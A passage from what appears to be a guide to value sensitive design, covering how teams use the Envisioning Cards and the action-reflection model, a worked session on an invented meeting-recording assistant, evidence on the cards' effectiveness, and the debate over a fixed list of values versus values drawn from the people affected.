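TH Köln's *Design Methodology* (2019) describes a class at a German university of applied sciences in which students shuffled the deck and then had to take at least one card from each of the four original suits. The rule left room for chance but prevented any group from spending the whole session on one kind of question. It is a sensible default for a team using the cards for the first time.

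A team doesn't need to use the whole deck. Ballard suggests a designer might spend time with three to five cards. At Umbrello and Yoo's pace, the 41 cards with printed themes would take from about two hours to more than ten, and a tired team would probably start to treat them as a checklist.

The choice of participants depends on what the team needs to learn. Designers working without stakeholders can meet at short notice and speak freely about an unreleased product's weaknesses, but they have to guess how other people live. A session with stakeholders replaces some of these guesses with experience, but takes more preparation, and employees may not speak openly in front of their managers. It can help to hold a short session among designers first, then take any unanswered questions to a second session with the people concerned. The cards do not require design training. In the United States,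 researchers have used them with homeless young people to explore how phones could help keep these young people safe, and the VSD Lab mentions the cards' use in designing national health care systems in East Africa.

Teams can use the cards to generate ideas, revise a prototype or criticise an existing concept. In an introductory course at the University of Washington where Ballard was a teaching assistant, students used a different deck, The Thing from the Future, to invent a future technology. They then used the Envisioning Cards to imagine how their invention might solve a problem for one user while causing wider effects on society and the environment. They wrote up the results as value scenarios, which are short stories about a technology's effects on people, like the one about PhoneTracker. This approach works well when a team can change direction without losing much, but if the invention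 is vague, the answers can be vague too.

Participants in a professional workshop listed in Friedman and colleagues' 2017 survey used the cards to anticipate the uses, benefits and harms of persuasion profiling, in which software learns what kind of appeal works best on each person. An established concept like this gives people something definite to criticise. But they may be unable to change it, as with Friedman and Hendry's analysis of cloud computing, so someone has to take their conclusions to the people who can.

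The Cologne class shows one way to reopen a settled design. Two teams of students had worked on the same problem all semester, and each had a solution. Their teacher split them into three new groups, each with members from both teams, so every group had two existing designs to compare. After using the cards, each group drew its revised design as a value sketch, a picture meant to express values without words. The groups found it hard not to explain their pictures aloud, so a facilitator who wants a usable record should also ask for a written list of changes.

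### Revising a prototype with the action-reflection model

In co-design, where people without design training help to create a product, participants may struggle to come up with ideas or to see weaknesses in their existing ones. To help with this, the value sensitive action-reflection model has participants alternate between working on a design and responding to prompts, given at set points, to reconsider it with values in mind.

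Daisy Yoo, Alina Huldtgren and colleagues used the model in 2013 with homeless young people, service providers and police officers. The description by Friedman and Hendry is detailed enough to follow:

1. **Make a prototype.** The researchers asked each participant to make a mobile phone that might help to keep a homeless young person safe, and told them that there were no right answers. Participants worked with paper and clay.
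2. **Choose a story.** Participants received 11 value scenarios from an earlier study, in which homeless young people and others had written about phones and safety. Each participant picked one and considered the prototype in the light of it.
3. **Record the result.** On a specification sheet, participants wrote down any changes they would make or explained why the story called for none.
4. **Use an Envisioning Card.** Participants then revised the prototype again, this time in response to a card.

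The stories can contain facts a designer would not guess. In the earlier study, one young man wrote that phones do not keep people safe, because someone who reports a crime to the police may be beaten up later for "snitching". A participant who had put a large emergency button on the prototype would have to reconsider the button after reading this. One young woman wrote that a hitchhiker with a phone to her ear is less likely to attract a "weirdo", whether or not the phone works, which is a use that a designer concentrating on software could easily miss.

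VSD researchers call such a story a stakeholder prompt, because stakeholders wrote it, and they call an Envisioning Card a designer prompt. The Everyday Ethics page on the model, *Value Sensitive Action Reflection Model*, describes the two revisions differently, with participants revising once from a stakeholder's perspective and once from a user's. This version is easy to run, but participants who imagine a stakeholder's perspective can draw only on their own knowledge, whereas they can learn something new from a story by someone who has slept on the street. Separating stakeholders from users also makes little sense in VSD, where users are stakeholders too. The page does add a useful final step, in which participants show their prototypes and reflect on them together.

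A team without stories can collect some before the session by asking people the product would affect to write a few lines each. The makers of the invented assistant could ask office workers to describe a time when a record of a meeting helped or harmed someone.

The specification sheet is the part most worth borrowing for other kinds of session. In their sample instruction, Friedman and colleagues ask participants to revise the design "if needed", so participants can leave it unchanged. But they have to give a reason, which other people can then examine. Without a sheet, a team may later forget that a good discussion produced no decision.

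### A session on the invented meeting assistant

Suppose the makers of the invented assistant set aside 90 minutes for a session with a designer, two engineers, a salesperson and two office workers from a firm that might buy the product. The group spends 10 minutes agreeing on the concept. It then spends 15 minutes on each of four cards, with 10 for the activity and 5 for the specification sheet. That leaves 20 minutes to review the results. Because the cards come in five suits, the group leaves pervasiveness for a later session and draws one card from each of the other four.

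In the starting concept, the assistant records every meeting in an employee's calendar and transcribes it in full. It emails a summary to everyone invited as soon as the meeting ends. The recordings and transcripts stay in the account of whoever called the meeting.

For the **Changing Hands** card, the group considers what happens when the account's owner leaves the firm. Under the original concept, a new manager inherits the old manager's account and everything in it. One of the office workers remembers a meeting with a former manager about sick leave and would not want a stranger to read the transcript. An engineer proposes a warning when an account changes hands. The facilitator asks what the office worker could do after seeing the warning, and nobody has an answer. The group changes the concept so that only the people who attended a meeting can read its transcript. A new manager receives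 the summaries of project meetings but nothing from one-to-one conversations.

**Choosing Not to Use.** The assistant still records every meeting, so an employee who objects has to speak up in front of everyone or stay away. The group imagines an ordinary day for such an employee. She misses a decision in the morning because she stayed out of the meeting, and by the afternoon her manager has asked whether she has something to hide. The engineers change the default so that the assistant records nothing until someone switches it on. Anyone invited can ask in advance for it to stay off, and the assistant does not reveal who asked. If someone does ask, a person takes minutes, which go into the same folder as the automatic summaries so that nobody misses them. The second office worker points out that in a meeting of three people it will be easy to guess who asked. The group writes on the sheet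 that it has no solution to this.

**Perceptions of a Value.** The group chooses accountability. The salesperson, who has been using it as a selling point, takes it to mean that a firm can check who promised what. The office workers think it means that managers have to answer for their decisions, and they fear that a full transcript would mostly hold junior staff to half-formed ideas. The group revises the concept so that, instead of keeping every word, the assistant lists decisions and promises, asks each person named to confirm their own, and then deletes the transcript. But a deaf colleague may rely on the full text to follow what people said, so the group keeps live captions during the meeting and makes a note to ask deaf employees how long they need the text afterwards.

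**Pause.** The summary still goes out as soon as the meeting ends, which everyone had considered an advantage. The group looks for places where it would be better to wait. It decides that the assistant should hold the summary until the next working morning so that people can correct what it has attributed to them. An absent colleague who needs to know a decision the same day will have to ask someone. The group also applies the card to its own plans. The engineers agree to postpone a planned score for how much each person contributes to a meeting until they have seen how staff react to being recorded at all.

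In the last 20 minutes, the group goes through the sheet and separates decisions from guesses. The engineers can change the default setting, but they don't know whether employees would dare to use the private request, so one of them agrees to ask staff at two firms. The salesperson doubts that employers will pay for an assistant that is switched off by default, and the group writes this doubt next to the change. If someone later proposes reversing the default, the sheet will show what the default was for and who the group expected to object.

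Another group could draw the same four cards and end up with a different product, such as one that keeps the transcripts but restricts who can search them. The cards give a team subjects to consider but no rule for choosing between the answers. The group in the example settled the dispute over accountability largely in the office workers' favour, perhaps because it included two office workers and no manager.

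### Signs that a session is failing

The clearest sign that a session has failed is that the design does not change. A team may list a dozen harms, agree that they are serious and leave with the concept it brought. The specification sheet shows this if the team has to give a reason whenever it records "no change". An engineer can check a reason such as "The assistant never stores names, so a successor would learn nothing about anyone", but cannot check "We will bear this in mind".

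A less obvious mistake is to give every card the same answer. If Changing Hands, Choosing Not to Use and Pause all lead to another paragraph in the privacy policy, the team is treating every problem as one of informing people. The facilitator can rule that answer out for the next card. Answering every card with a new feature is also a warning sign. Some problems are easier to solve by collecting less data or dropping a function, and a team that never considers this will make the product more complicated with each card.

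Another warning sign is talk of "users" or "society" in general. The facilitator can then point to one role on the stakeholder list and ask how the design would change an ordinary day for someone in that role. If nobody knows, the team can ask about it in an interview.

If one senior person answers every card while the others nod, a few minutes of silent writing before each discussion will bring out more views. A group may also spend the whole activity arguing about whether a card applies. It is usually quicker to try the activity and, if it leads nowhere after a few minutes, to note why and draw another card.

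A lively session can also mislead a team. After imagining a worried employee in detail for an hour, designers may feel that they have met one, and "employees want the recording off" can go from the sheet into the product plan without anyone having asked an employee. The team can catch this mistake more easily if it marks each statement about people as either a guess or something a person in that position has said. A session in which every card produces a change is also somewhat suspect, because a team eager to please the facilitator may alter parts of the design that were already sound.

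## What studies show about the cards

Four studies of the Envisioning Cards describe how people used them. None included a group that worked on the same problem without the cards, and none followed a design through to a finished product. To find out whether the cards work, researchers have to compare what similar people design with and without them, because a lively session can persuade participants that the cards worked even if they didn't.

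### Changes to a prototype

Yoo, Huldtgren and colleagues (2013) came closest to observing a card's effect on a design, in *A value sensitive action-reflection model*. In their project on phone safety, homeless young people, service providers and police officers each made a prototype, revised it in response to a story, and then saw a card, so the researchers could look at what each person changed after seeing the card.

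According to *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021), a survey of techniques, the stories drew participants' attention to the specific setting in which people would use the phone, while the cards drew it to more general social concerns that designers easily neglect. Ballard says using the cards led to "divergent thinking" about such concerns, meaning that participants explored new directions instead of settling on one.

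However, the card always came last. By then each participant had already worked on the phone twice, so some of the final changes may have come from the extra time or from a story the participant was still thinking about. If half the participants had started with the card, the researchers could have separated the card's effect from the effect of coming last. Another group, told only to revise the prototype twice, would have shown how much people improve a design without a prompt.

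Researchers can learn what someone thought was important from a model phone they made of paper and clay, but not whether carrying a working version would make a young person safer.

### Persuasion profiles and cloud computing

In 2011 Maurits Kaptein and colleagues wrote about the professional workshop on persuasion profiling and identified a conflict between control and autonomy. For example, a shop that knows a customer always buys when shown the message "only two left" has some control over a decision that the customer believes is free. The workshop is evidence that professionals can use the cards to discuss a technology's harms. But persuasion profiling raises obvious ethical questions, so they might well have discussed manipulation without the cards.

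Friedman and Hendry were the only participants in their 2012 analysis of cloud computing, which raised the concern about electricity. The analysis shows what experts can do with the deck, but it is hard to tell how much the cards contributed, because people who study the effects of technology may think of this concern without them. Friedman and Hendry discuss the energy that server farms use again in the opening pages of their 2019 book, as a general observation about computing.

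### A classroom study

The most detailed figures come from an undergraduate course on time and design that Ballard taught online in early 2021. In one class of just under two hours, each group of students chose an internet-connected device, redesigned it to wear out sooner, redesigned it again to be better for the environment, and then applied two cards. The cards came from the eight that Ballard had written to fill gaps in the deck, so the study tests the format more than the published cards.

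Ballard analysed work from ten groups and written reflections from 29 students, picking out 54 passages and sorting them by what the students had done with a card's idea:

| What the passage showed | Share of the 54 passages |
|---|---|
| A change to the design | 33.3% |
| Thinking about the idea without changing the design | 40.7% |
| A report of discussion only | 5.6% |
| A misunderstanding | 20.4% |

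One group decided that an automatic pet treat dispenser should be compostable. Another gave a Google Home speaker a feature that detects damage and tells the owner how to arrange a repair. A group working on smart light bulbs noted that the bulbs' radio waves might affect insects, but did not change the design.

A second person coded just over half the passages and agreed with Ballard well beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports Ballard's sorting but not the choice of passages, which was also Ballard's. None of the four categories covers a group that ignored its card. The order of the tasks is also a problem. The students had redesigned their devices to be better for the environment just before using the cards, so a compostable dispenser could have come from that earlier task.

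Ballard counted three misunderstandings across the ten groups. The Do Less card is about resisting the pressure to be productive, but one group responded by considering how smart locks could save time at home. Another group, given a card about whose time a product uses up, pointed out that people with more money would be able to use smart lights, which is true but has little to do with time.

Ballard attributes such mistakes mainly to the students' inexperience with theory, but most product teams would know even less theory. The course did not include the work by Jenny Odell on which the Do Less card is based, so the group that misread the card had only the few words on it, as a team in a company would. Without a facilitator who knows the ideas behind the deck, a misreading like this could easily go unnoticed.

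### Who did the research

All four studies come from people connected to the deck. Friedman helped to create it, co-wrote two of the studies and chaired the committee for Ballard's dissertation. The second edition of the *Envisioning Cards* also credits Yoo, Hendry and Ballard. Janet Davis, who wrote about persuasion profiling with Kaptein, is a former student of the laboratory. Friedman and Hendry disclose that the Washington Research Foundation funded the deck's commercialisation.

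The deck's inventors know how to run a good session and which results to look for, so a company using the deck for the first time should expect weaker results than they reported. Inventors normally test their own tools first, and their involvement is no reason to think they misreported anything.

TH Köln describes a class in Germany, far from the laboratory. But the students also worked in new groups and drew their designs without words. Either of these could have altered the results, so the class cannot show what effect the cards had.

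### What Ballard found missing from the deck

Ballard's comparison of the published deck with theoretical works found more gaps than its silence on power and on how systems end.

Two cards, Environmental Sustainability and Material Longevity, deal with materials, and both concern a system's effect on the environment. Neither covers how people experience materials or why computer buyers so rarely think about them. Borning, Friedman and Nick Logler had argued in 2020 that economic forces help hide the material side of computing, through devices that are hard to repair and businesses that depend on constant growth. The deck omits this argument, although one of its makers had helped develop it. One of Ballard's new cards prompts designers to consider the cost of disposing of their product, which local governments usually pay.

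The cards also leave out repair. The Obsolescence card comes close to covering it, but the Reimagining Infrastructure card encourages designers to think about new infrastructure instead of maintaining what already exists.

The deck covers long periods of time well but has little on how people experience time day to day, or on who gives up time so that others can save it. Ballard gives the example of a cosmetics company whose couriers may have to work weekends so that customers get their orders on time. The company could promise delivery in three to five days instead of 24 hours. A team using the Indirect Stakeholders card could think of this, but nothing in the deck prompts it directly.

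Ballard links the deck's omission of power to VSD as a whole, which has not historically included criticism of systems such as capitalism or racism. Only two of the cards Ballard examined mentioned animals, but the second edition has since added non-human examples of stakeholders.

This critique depends on which theories the deck is compared with. A comparison with works on disability, for instance, would probably reveal different gaps. The critique is also based on reading the cards rather than studying teams that use them, so it cannot show that those teams overlook repair or couriers' weekends.

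### Experiments with other decks

Researchers have tested other card decks experimentally, often to see whether they make ideas more original. The deck in *Fictionation*, based on design fiction and illogical thinking, increased the novelty and variety of industrial design students' ideas. In *Leveraging Creativity of Design Students with a Magic Based Inspiration Tool*, 30 novice designers used pictures and videos of magic tricks as inspiration. Their ideas were significantly more original but less feasible.

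These results suggest that cards can change the ideas people come up with, but originality is a poor way to judge the Envisioning Cards. For the invented meeting assistant, "ask before recording" is unoriginal but might be the most useful change a team could make.

Cards can also discourage people from thinking for themselves. *Evaluating the Use of Persuasive Design Cards for Novice Designers* reports on four workshop sessions with cards about influencing users' behaviour. Some participants neglected their own or their colleagues' ideas because they trusted the cards more. The same could happen with a deck about values, especially one from a well-known university laboratory. An employee might dismiss a concern because no card mentions it.

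Research on other card decks is more encouraging. *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) presents cards on the ethics of technology, similar in purpose to the Envisioning Cards, and reports observations of groups using them. Participants could sort and compare the physical cards, and the deck helped put participants on a more equal footing. One of them, a veteran of the software industry, said that ethical considerations usually come in "retrospectively". Nurain, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Card-Based Design Tool to Bridge Academic Research & Design Practice*, worked with 14 student designers and eight professionals, and found that cards helped them use research on how societies cope with crises. Both teams were studying their own decks.

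### How many designers use cards

Hsieh, Halperin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 103 design practitioners, nearly all in Taiwan, for *What is in the Cards*. Only 18 had used design cards of any kind in their work, most often in workshops. Another 44 had heard of them but never used them.

Most of those 44 said the cards did not suit their work or offered little practical help. Of the responses, 18 per cent mentioned not knowing how to apply the cards, 21 per cent mentioned the time or money required, and 9 per cent said their company or team had no custom of using them. When the researchers asked for the names of particular decks, they got only two answers, IDEO Method Cards and Bootleg Method Cards, and nobody named the Envisioning Cards.

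The sample came from online design communities in one region, and more than half the respondents had worked in design for two years or less, so the percentages may not apply to other designers. The survey measured use and opinions, which don't reliably show whether cards improve a design. Many respondents who saw little value in cards had never tried them.

Hsieh and colleagues also classified 161 decks published between 1952 and 2020. Most were for the early stages of design, and the fewest were for implementation, when a team builds the product. A team that makes good decisions with cards at the start may therefore find few decks to help it later, when deadlines and costs put those decisions at risk.

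The Envisioning Cards avoid some of the barriers in the survey. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) rates them as inexpensive and quick to use, but hard to scale to many participants or complex AI systems. Their low cost and speed do not address the most common complaint, that cards do not fit the work.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether the cards work better than an unaided discussion by randomly assigning working product teams to one of three kinds of session. Some teams would use Envisioning Cards. Others would spend the same length of time discussing whom their product might affect and how to improve it. The rest would get blank cards and a timer, and would be told to think of a new effect on someone each time the timer rang. If the teams with blank cards did as well as those with printed cards, the benefit would come from dividing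 up the time rather than from the words on the cards.

Every team would start with a written concept and a stakeholder list, and finish by recording its changes and reasons on the same form. Otherwise, the form might explain why the teams with cards did better.

If the researchers scored teams by counting their ideas about stakeholders or the distant future, the deck would have an unfair advantage, because those topics are printed on it. They could instead interview people each product would affect, before any session, and list their worries. Scorers who did not know which kind of session a team had attended would then judge how well each revised design dealt with those worries.

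The researchers would have to compare whole teams, because members of a team influence one another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary between teams), they would need about 64 teams for each of the three kinds of session, or 192 in all. If they had only ten groups, as in the classroom study, and split them evenly between two kinds of session, they could reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or more. University courses could supply enough teams for a first trial, though student teams don't have to negotiate with a sales department.

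With working teams, the researchers could return after the products had been in use for six months and check which changes remained. For the invented meeting assistant, they would ask employees at the firms that bought it whether they know how to prevent a recording and have ever felt able to do so.

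## Finding the values at stake: from a list or from the people affected

Once a team knows whom its product may help or harm, it has to name the values involved. It can consult a list that the founders of VSD published or try to learn the values from the people affected. This choice is central to the dispute about VSD, because a team that overlooks a value at this stage will not write requirements for it or test whether the product supports it.

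### The founders' list

Friedman and Kahn discussed 12 values in a 2003 handbook chapter on ethics and design. In 2006 Friedman, Kahn and Borning added courtesy, and Friedman and Hendry reprinted the resulting list of 13 in their book.

| Value | Working definition |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | People's physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | The right to possess an object or information, use and manage it, earn income from it and leave it to others |
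| Privacy | A person's claim or right to decide what others may learn about them |
| Freedom from bias | The absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Everyone's ability to use the technology successfully |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show goodwill, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | People's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them reach their goals |
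| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by competent people who know and understand what they are agreeing to |
| Accountability | The possibility of tracing an action to the person, people or institution behind it |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time, including what changes and what stays the same |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
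| Environmental sustainability | Ecosystems that meet present needs without compromising future generations |

Nine of the original 12 values rest on the moral traditions of deontology, which concerns duties and rights, and consequentialism, in which the results of an action determine whether it is right. The other three, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability, were unusual subjects for research on computers at the time. Friedman and Kahn warned that some of the values overlap. Asking employees for informed consent to a recording, for example, also protects their privacy and autonomy. They also warned that the list was incomplete, and mentioned compassion, humour, friendship and musicality among the many values left out.

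They hoped the list would help persuade designers to consider human values, to which designers gave little time or money in 2003. The chapter suggested that the 12 values had "a distinct claim on resources in the design process". Readers could take this to mean that these values deserved more resources than any value left off the list. Friedman and Hendry concede that the wording was ambiguous and explain that the phrase referred to human values in general.

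A list with definitions also saves work, because a team can build on earlier projects instead of analysing each value from scratch. In 2000, Friedman, Kahn and Daniel Howe analysed trust in online systems. They proposed that people trust someone who could harm them when they believe that person would not. Someone deciding whether to trust therefore has to judge what harm is possible, how much goodwill the other party has, and whether a particular harm would fall outside the relationship. The makers of the invented meeting assistant could turn this analysis into questions for employees. What could your manager do with a transcript? Do you expect your manager to do it? Whom would you blame if a hacker published it?

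To use the list, a team goes through the benefits and harms it has written down for each stakeholder and asks which values each one involves. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a companion robot, which may affect a person's psychological welfare and identity and raises questions of accountability and moral personhood (here, whether the robot itself deserves moral consideration). Moral personhood is not on the list, and neither are creativity and productivity, which appear in the 2006 chapter's discussion of how a video window might improve an office worker's mood. The founders evidently did not treat the 13 values as the only permissible answers.

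Some harms from the invented assistant are easy to match with the list. If the software handles a speaker's accent badly, the value at stake is freedom from bias. The former minute-taker's lost hours affect human welfare, which includes material well-being. An employee who stops thinking aloud in meetings because of the transcript is harder to place. Autonomy comes closest, but she can still decide and plan as she likes. She has lost the freedom to be wrong in front of her colleagues. A team that writes down only "autonomy" may add a consent button, which would leave her as cautious as before.

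### The case against starting from a list

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche object to this way of working in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009). The list contains values that researchers in human-computer interaction already studied. The critics argue that by publishing it, VSD's founders gave those values a further advantage over the ones stakeholders hold, which may be quite different. A VSD team is supposed to check its conceptual work through interviews and fieldwork, but researchers who start an interview with set categories may fail to notice an answer that fits none of them.

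Le Dantec and colleagues prefer to begin with the people concerned and let them set the agenda. They recommend the photo elicitation interview, in which participants photograph parts of their own lives and then discuss the pictures with a researcher. Participants have more power than in an ordinary interview because their pictures determine the topics. They may begin with a bus station or a borrowed phone, which a researcher's questions about privacy would probably not bring up.

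The paper illustrates this approach with three case studies, one with homeless people. Such cases can show that people describe their values in specific and local terms when they control the conversation. They are weaker evidence that researchers using a list would miss those values. To show that, researchers would have to send a second team to the same people with the list and see which values the team missed.

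Ole Sejer Iversen, Kim Halskov and Tuck Wah Leong argue in *Rekindling Values in Participatory Design* (2010) that designers should work with stakeholders to develop values during the project, as well as to discover existing ones. If they are right, no method can produce a complete set of values at the outset, because some do not exist yet. For example, an office worker may have no opinion about who should be allowed to correct a summary of her remarks until she first reads one, and may then form a strong opinion. In *The Value of Values* (2009), Halloran and colleagues used design workshops and interactive prototypes to elicit values and concluded that values emerge "whether or not we look for them".

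If values keep emerging throughout a project, any flaws in the founders' list do less damage, provided that the team keeps working with stakeholders and is willing to change its mind. A team that consults people only once lacks that protection, whether it starts with a list or with photographs.

In *Values as Hypotheses* (2015), Nassim JafariNaimi, Lisa Nathan and Ian Hargraves criticize both approaches. They reject the idea that designers first identify values and then apply them to a design, and this criticism applies about equally whether the values come from a handbook or an interview. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they propose treating a value as a hypothesis that helps people examine their situation, what they could do about it and how each course of action might change it. People learn what the value means in that situation by acting on it.

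Suppose the makers of the invented assistant think that accountability matters in meetings. If they identify and apply this value, they define it and build a feature to fit the definition, such as a permanent transcript. If they treat it as a hypothesis, they first look at the office again to see who breaks promises and who suffers for it, and then try the transcript. If managers stop making promises as soon as the assistant is running, the team has learned that the feature does not work and that accountability in this office depends on managers being willing to commit themselves.

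The comparison with science is limited because a physicist can test a hypothesis against a measurement, whereas the team needs another value to conclude that its trial went badly. Here, it must already believe that staff benefit when managers make promises. JafariNaimi and colleagues give designers a good reason to keep revising their understanding of a value, but designers still need some values to start from.

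### Whether some values are universal

A list is easier to defend if people everywhere hold the values on it. In 2006 Friedman, Kahn and Borning claimed that certain values are universal and counted this claim among the eight features that distinguish VSD. They presented it as a finding of psychology and anthropology, not as the conclusion of a philosophical argument. They said that people in different cultures express the same value in different ways. For example, Inuit families living in an igloo have no separate rooms but follow conventions that give them some privacy.

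The founders thought that only some values are universal. In 2003 Friedman and Kahn argued that human welfare and property are, but accepted that some cultures favour cooperation and others competition. A system designed for one culture might therefore not suit another unless its designers made it adaptable. The founders also observed that describing values abstractly reveals more agreement between cultures, while describing particular acts reveals more variation.

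That observation limits what a designer can do with the claim. A team may accept that everyone values privacy in some form and still not know whether the staff of a particular office mind their manager reading a transcript. The claim is more useful in an argument with a client. If an employer says that people in its country do not care about privacy, a designer who believes in universal values has reason to doubt it.

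Other researchers dispute the evidence. Saab (2008), in *An Ethnorelative Framework for Information System Design*, attributes privacy and autonomy to individualist cultures, and values such as group cohesion to collectivist ones, but acknowledges that this alternative also needs more evidence. Johri and Nair (2011), in *The Role of Design Values in Information System Development for Human Benefit*, applied VSD to an e-government project in India but rejected its position on universal values. They found several matters less clear-cut in the field than in the framework. Some contradictions between values remained unresolved, and some people had access to the technology only through an intermediary.

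Alan Borning, who had co-written the original claim, turned against it in 2012. Writing with Michael Muller, he warned that people who believe in universal values sometimes come to believe that their own group is the keeper of those values and must impose them on others, "with sometimes tragic consequences". Scientific evidence is not a sufficient safeguard, because people have often cited science to justify abusing those with less power. Borning and Muller also thought the claim had discouraged researchers from adopting VSD. They recommended that VSD take no position and that each project adopt and defend its own.

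This lets researchers who could not accept the old claim use the method, but it also lets a project team choose whichever position suits them. A firm selling the hypothetical assistant in a country with weak employment law could declare privacy a local value that its customers do not share. Under Borning and Muller's proposal, the firm would have to defend this position openly, which offers some protection if people outside the firm read the defence.

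The founders' later publications moved in the same direction. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues summarised the theory of VSD under nine headings, and universal values were not among them. Two years later, Friedman and Hendry wrote that VSD has no definitive answer on whether such values exist. But they argued that the method nudges designers towards well-being, dignity and justice, which they described as universal. They said it does this by defining values with a focus on ethics, requiring attention to indirect stakeholders, bringing conflicts between values into the open, and considering social arrangements together with the technology.

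Universal values thus went from being a premise of the method in 2006 to an expected result of using it in 2019. The newer position is easier to accept because a team need not agree with it before starting. But it is also a prediction, and it could be wrong. A team might list everyone its product would harm, discuss the harm at length and still decide that the profits are worth it.

### What a list is good for

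The founders have never withdrawn the list. Friedman and Hendry accept that any list favours the values on it and the groups who identify with those values, and that stakeholders could draw up their own. But they argue that a method that names no values misses a chance to bring some into the conversation, particularly where engineers are not used to discussing values. With the list, an engineer who wants to spend a week on privacy can cite a published source that treats privacy as part of the job.

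Borning and Muller defend lists for a related reason. Many teams do not have time for extensive fieldwork, and without a list they may consider only the values that happen to occur to them. Even a team that does fieldwork may overlook less with a list. People recording their working day with a camera may never photograph anything connected with environmental sustainability, and nobody in the invented assistant's office is likely to mention the electricity used to store recordings. Borning and Muller ask anyone who publishes a list to say who wrote it, and they point out that Western academics from the upper middle class wrote this one.

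Friedman and Hendry compare the dispute to one about the capabilities approach, a theory that judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum wants a definite list of capabilities in every country's constitution. Amartya Sen has been less specific, but commentators take him to favour letting each group select and rank its own. The VSD list has much less authority than a constitution, because nobody can sue a company for ignoring a table in a design handbook the way citizens can sue a government over a constitutional right. Leaving a value off the list therefore does less harm than leaving it out of a constitution would, but including it also protects it less.

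Borning and Muller saw the Envisioning Cards as progress because they thought VSD had moved from prescribing values to suggesting things to consider. The cards avoid part of the objection. The "Perceptions of a Value" card does not tell a team which value to discuss, and the blank card can hold any value. A team that uses the blank card with office workers may well arrive at a value such as "the freedom to be wrong in front of colleagues".

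The makers of the deck still chose the subjects of the printed cards. Environmental Sustainability, which is on the list of 13, also has its own card, while the repair of old devices has none. Designers who use the deck by themselves will also answer its open questions with their own values, and the result may be narrower than the founders' list. The cards are less prescriptive than the list, but they address the criticism from Le Dantec and colleagues only when the people affected take part. The cards also did not replace the list. In 2017 Friedman and colleagues still recommended it as an aid to orientation, but warned that designers could misuse it to favour some values over others that matter just as much.

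### Ways of asking people

Le Dantec and colleagues also remarked that values are difficult to talk about. Friedman and colleagues agree that direct questions such as "What is privacy?" often produce little, because people hold ideas they cannot readily put into words. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* goes further and questions whether values are preferences inside people's minds that they can report when asked. It uses discursive psychology, which studies what people do with words, to analyse how designers respond when interviewers ask about values in their work. The same doubt applies to other interviews. An employee asked whether she values accountability can hardly say no, especially if her employer arranged the interview.

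#### Interviews about a particular feature

VSD interviewers therefore usually start with something concrete. They ask whether it is all right for a technology to have a particular feature, and then ask why. Friedman and colleagues imagine an older person who objects to a video system that lets relatives check on her. Asked why, she says that she is happy for her family to know she has visitors, but not who they are. Asked why again, she says that she might have a new friend, and that this is none of their business. The first answer reveals a conflict between reassuring the family and controlling what it learns. The second shows what privacy means to her without requiring her to define it.

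Interviewers can also vary the amount of information or the number of people involved. Munson and colleagues asked how comfortable people would be if others could search public records by state, by city, by neighbourhood, by home address and by name. Friedman asked adolescents about copying commercial software for themselves, for friends and for sale. Such questions can show when something stops being acceptable, which a single yes or no would not show. For the invented assistant, an interviewer could ask about sending a summary to the people in the meeting, to their department and to the whole firm.

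These interviews depend on the interviewer knowing which features to ask about. Interviewers won't ask whether a use of old transcripts is all right if nobody has thought of that use. Researchers can also bring back a list when they analyse the answers. For the study of the plaza camera, Friedman and colleagues wrote a 36-page manual for sorting what people had said, which defines privacy in almost the same words as the list. They also drew categories from the answers themselves, and the manual has one for property, although the study was about privacy. One person thought the university might be entitled to film because it owned the plaza, while another felt a kind of property right in their own image.

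#### Sketches and stories

Drawings can show how people think a technology works, which affects what they want from it. Friedman and colleagues asked people to draw a secure connection on the web. One person drew information scrambled in transit, and another drew a protective box around a particular place. Someone who imagines a box may expect a website to keep information safe after it arrives, which a secure connection does not guarantee. A drawing is rarely clear on its own, so the researchers also analysed what people said about their drawings. In Jill Woelfer's study of phones and homeless young people, participants marked safe and unsafe areas on a map of the neighbourhood, which tied their stories about safety to real places.

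The stories in that study came from homeless young people, service providers and police officers, and some later served as prompts in the co-design project. One homeless young man wrote that he would use his phone to record police officers when they harassed him. A service provider might not have thought of this, and a police officer would probably not have proposed it. The value is accountability, which is on the founders' list, but a design team reading only the list might have applied it to the young people and not to the police.

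Stories show a value in a sequence of events, so a reader can see who does what to whom. They also favour people who write easily. This exercise was less open than it looks, because the researchers chose safety in advance by asking how a phone could keep a homeless young person safe. Participants could say what safety meant to them, but someone who cared more about staying in touch with a sister had to present that as a matter of safety or leave it out.

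#### Photographs and generated images

Photo interviews let participants choose the subject and produce richer descriptions than a questionnaire that asks people to rate abstract values. They reveal less about what people would give up. An employee may photograph the kitchen where colleagues talk freely, but the picture does not show whether she would accept being recorded there in return for going home an hour earlier. People also cannot photograph something that has not happened yet. Taking photos in an office makes colleagues indirect stakeholders, and they may not want to appear in a study.

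Arzberger, Lagos Rojas and Colombo use AI-generated images in place of participants' photographs. They argue that the usual methods identify which values are at play but overlook how people interpret them through their social identities and experience. For example, two employees may both say "respect", but one means being left alone and the other means being asked for an opinion. With generated images, a participant can show a fear or a hope that she could not photograph. But the software also adds details she did not ask for, so an interviewer needs to check which parts of the image she regards as her own.

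#### Watching over a longer period

Some values become visible only after people have lived with a technology for a while. Nathan studied a new ecovillage, a community organised around environmental sustainability, where residents used email to share information. Using email sometimes conflicted with the community's commitment to equal access, because it could leave out residents with little money or technical experience. If Nathan had asked residents about their values before anyone used email, they might have talked about the environment and taken equal access for granted. But such a study takes time, and a company is unlikely to wait a year before choosing a default setting, although it can keep observing after release.

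#### A recent case: a robot for social anxiety

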